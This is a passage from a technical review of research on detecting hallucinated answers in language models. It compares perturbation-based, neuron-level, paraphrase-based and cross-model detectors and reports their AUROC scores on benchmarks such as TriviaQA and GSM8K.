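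The gain probably doesn't come only from making the answers more random. In one experiment on GSM8K, making token sampling more random eventually stopped improving the detection of wrong answers, while adding noise to the activations still helped. Perturbation did better here than in Kalita and Singh's results on clean images, where output stability added almost nothing beyond confidence.

Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Shaking to Reveal*, instead treat high sensitivity as a sign that an answer is true. They add a short piece of distracting text after the finished answer and measure how far an intermediate hidden state moves. They reason that the model has strong evidence for a true answer, which the distraction can disrupt, but little evidence for a false one.

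With 100 labelled examples for training, Luo and colleagues' detector had an average AUROC of 0.754 for Llama-3-8B and 0.727 for Qwen2.5-7B. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on undisturbed hidden states, scored 0.717 and 0.680. But Luo and colleagues trained both the distracting text and an encoder of the hidden states to make true answers move more than false ones. Without the encoder, the average for Llama fell to 0.658. The result shows that a classifier can separate the two kinds of answer, but it isn't evidence that true answers are naturally more sensitive.

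### Neurons linked to false answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons whose activity predicts a false answer. For each feed-forward neuron, they divided the length of the vector it adds to its layer's output by the length of the whole output. This ratio measures the neuron's activation level, weighted by its outgoing connections, rather than its sensitivity.

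They asked each model TriviaQA questions, ten times each, and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They then trained a classifier on the neurons' contributions, with a penalty that reduces most of its weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights, fewer than 0.1% of the total, are the "H-neurons".

On new TriviaQA answers, half of them false, the H-neuron classifiers for six models were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, the H-neuron classifiers were right 66% to 76% of the time. On questions about things that don't exist, they were right 72% to 97% of the time for five models, but only 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, where the random-neuron classifier was right 51% of the time.

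Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's incorrect objections and follow harmful instructions. They concluded that these neurons promote compliance in general, and that inventing an answer is one form of compliance.

A replication supports the prediction but not the idea that these particular neurons are special. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and got AUROCs of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions from web searches. But 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had not selected. When they resampled the training data, the average overlap between selections was 0.45 to 0.69, depending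 on the dataset, where 1 means identical selections.

Setting the nine selected neurons to zero did not make the model more truthful. Its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. As in the image classifiers, simply removing the neurons associated with errors did not fix the errors.

The classifiers also transfer poorly to very different tasks. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained them separately on six domains, including trivia, law, finance and computer code, for five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 within the training domain but 0.563 on a different one. Gao and colleagues' biomedical test involved factual recall, like the training data, but Vaddi and Vaddi's domains include judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws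 in code, so a "false answer" is a different kind of mistake in each. A tester would therefore need labelled examples from the domain where the model will be used.

### Rewording the question

Changing the wording of a prompt is the closest equivalent to blurring or rotating an image. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports that even minimal additions, whether polite, random or toxic, changed models' outputs and internal computation and lowered most models' accuracy. This result concerns average accuracy and doesn't show that the answers most sensitive to wording are the most likely to be wrong.

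*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) measures this kind of sensitivity on physics questions. Each family of prompts presents the same problem in several ways, and the sensitivity is the largest fall in the correct answer's log-probability from the basic version. In 12 of 35 families that tested an irrelevant variable, Qwen2.5-7B's log-probability for the correct answer fell by at least 0.5, a drop of at least 39% in its probability. The measure requires the correct answer, so it can diagnose a weakness but can't detect errors on unlabelled questions.

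A tester can compare a model's answers to several paraphrases of a question without needing labels. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that sampling answers over paraphrases made confidence estimates more accurate without lowering the accuracy of the answers. Liu and colleagues instead shuffled the worked examples before the question. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, this barely changed the AUROC, from 0.765 to 0.761, while adding noise to the activations raised it to 0.827. On TriviaQA, the two methods helped about equally.

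Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use rewording to divide confident errors into two groups. They call an error a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly under some paraphrase, instruction or sampling setting, and a confabulation if it answers wrongly every time and never expresses uncertainty. The classification depends on how many versions they try, since one more paraphrase might produce the right answer, but the labels from about ten paraphrases largely agreed with those from the full set of 30.

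When 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations were tested on two models, confabulations were the hardest errors to correct, and the detection methods were poor at finding them. The detection methods gave higher scores to responses that already expressed uncertainty, where a user has less need for a warning.

### False answers that stay the same

Language models sometimes give the same false answer every time they are sampled. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B gave identical answers in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Any score based on disagreement between the runs would fail to flag these answers.

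In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's preferred answer. They counted such errors in Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. Disagreement between samples can therefore reveal a smaller share of the errors in larger models.

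They then tested detectors on the two kinds of error separately. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before calculating their entropy, had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Much of this drop follows from the definition of self-consistent errors, which are those on which the samples agree. The results for trained classifiers are more informative. Those using the model's hidden states did worse on self-consistent errors (0.75 to 0.86) than on inconsistent ones (0.86 to 0.96), even when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

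Confidence may still contain some information about these errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which models gave an average probability of at least 95%. More than 68% of the confident errors persisted over ten samples, and agreement between samples separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the final layer's output, which depends partly on how the model spreads the remaining probability, did better, at 0.686 and 0.732.

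These experiments test random sampling, but an answer that stays the same across samples might still be sensitive to a disturbance inside the model. Okutomi (2026) tested this in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* by adding small random changes to the numerical representation of yes-or-no factual questions. For each of three models, Okutomi measured how far the final hidden state moved on 40 questions with confident correct answers and 40 with confident wrong ones. The average movement was 16.8 for correct answers and 17.1 for wrong ones in Llama-3.1-8B, 15.0 and 15.3 in a DeepSeek model, and 4.5 for both groups in Qwen2.5-7B.

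The comparison has a serious weakness because Okutomi sorted the questions by GPT-4.1-mini's answers, not by those of the three models whose hidden states he measured. Llama may have correctly answered some of the questions that GPT-4.1-mini got wrong. The groups are also small. If the values are roughly normally distributed, Llama's difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54, but the confidence interval extends to about 0.65. The experiment therefore gives no sign that confident errors are unusually sensitive, but it can't rule out a moderate difference.

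The prompt had a much larger effect than the type of question. Asking Llama to check for missing evidence before answering reduced the average movement from 17.0 to 10.2. Someone comparing sensitivity scores from differently worded prompts could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a difference in reliability.

A second model can help detect some of the errors that the first one repeats. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore gave each answer to another model and trained a classifier on that model's hidden states too. Combining the two classifiers raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. This method does not measure either model's sensitivity, and it still needs labelled answers for training.
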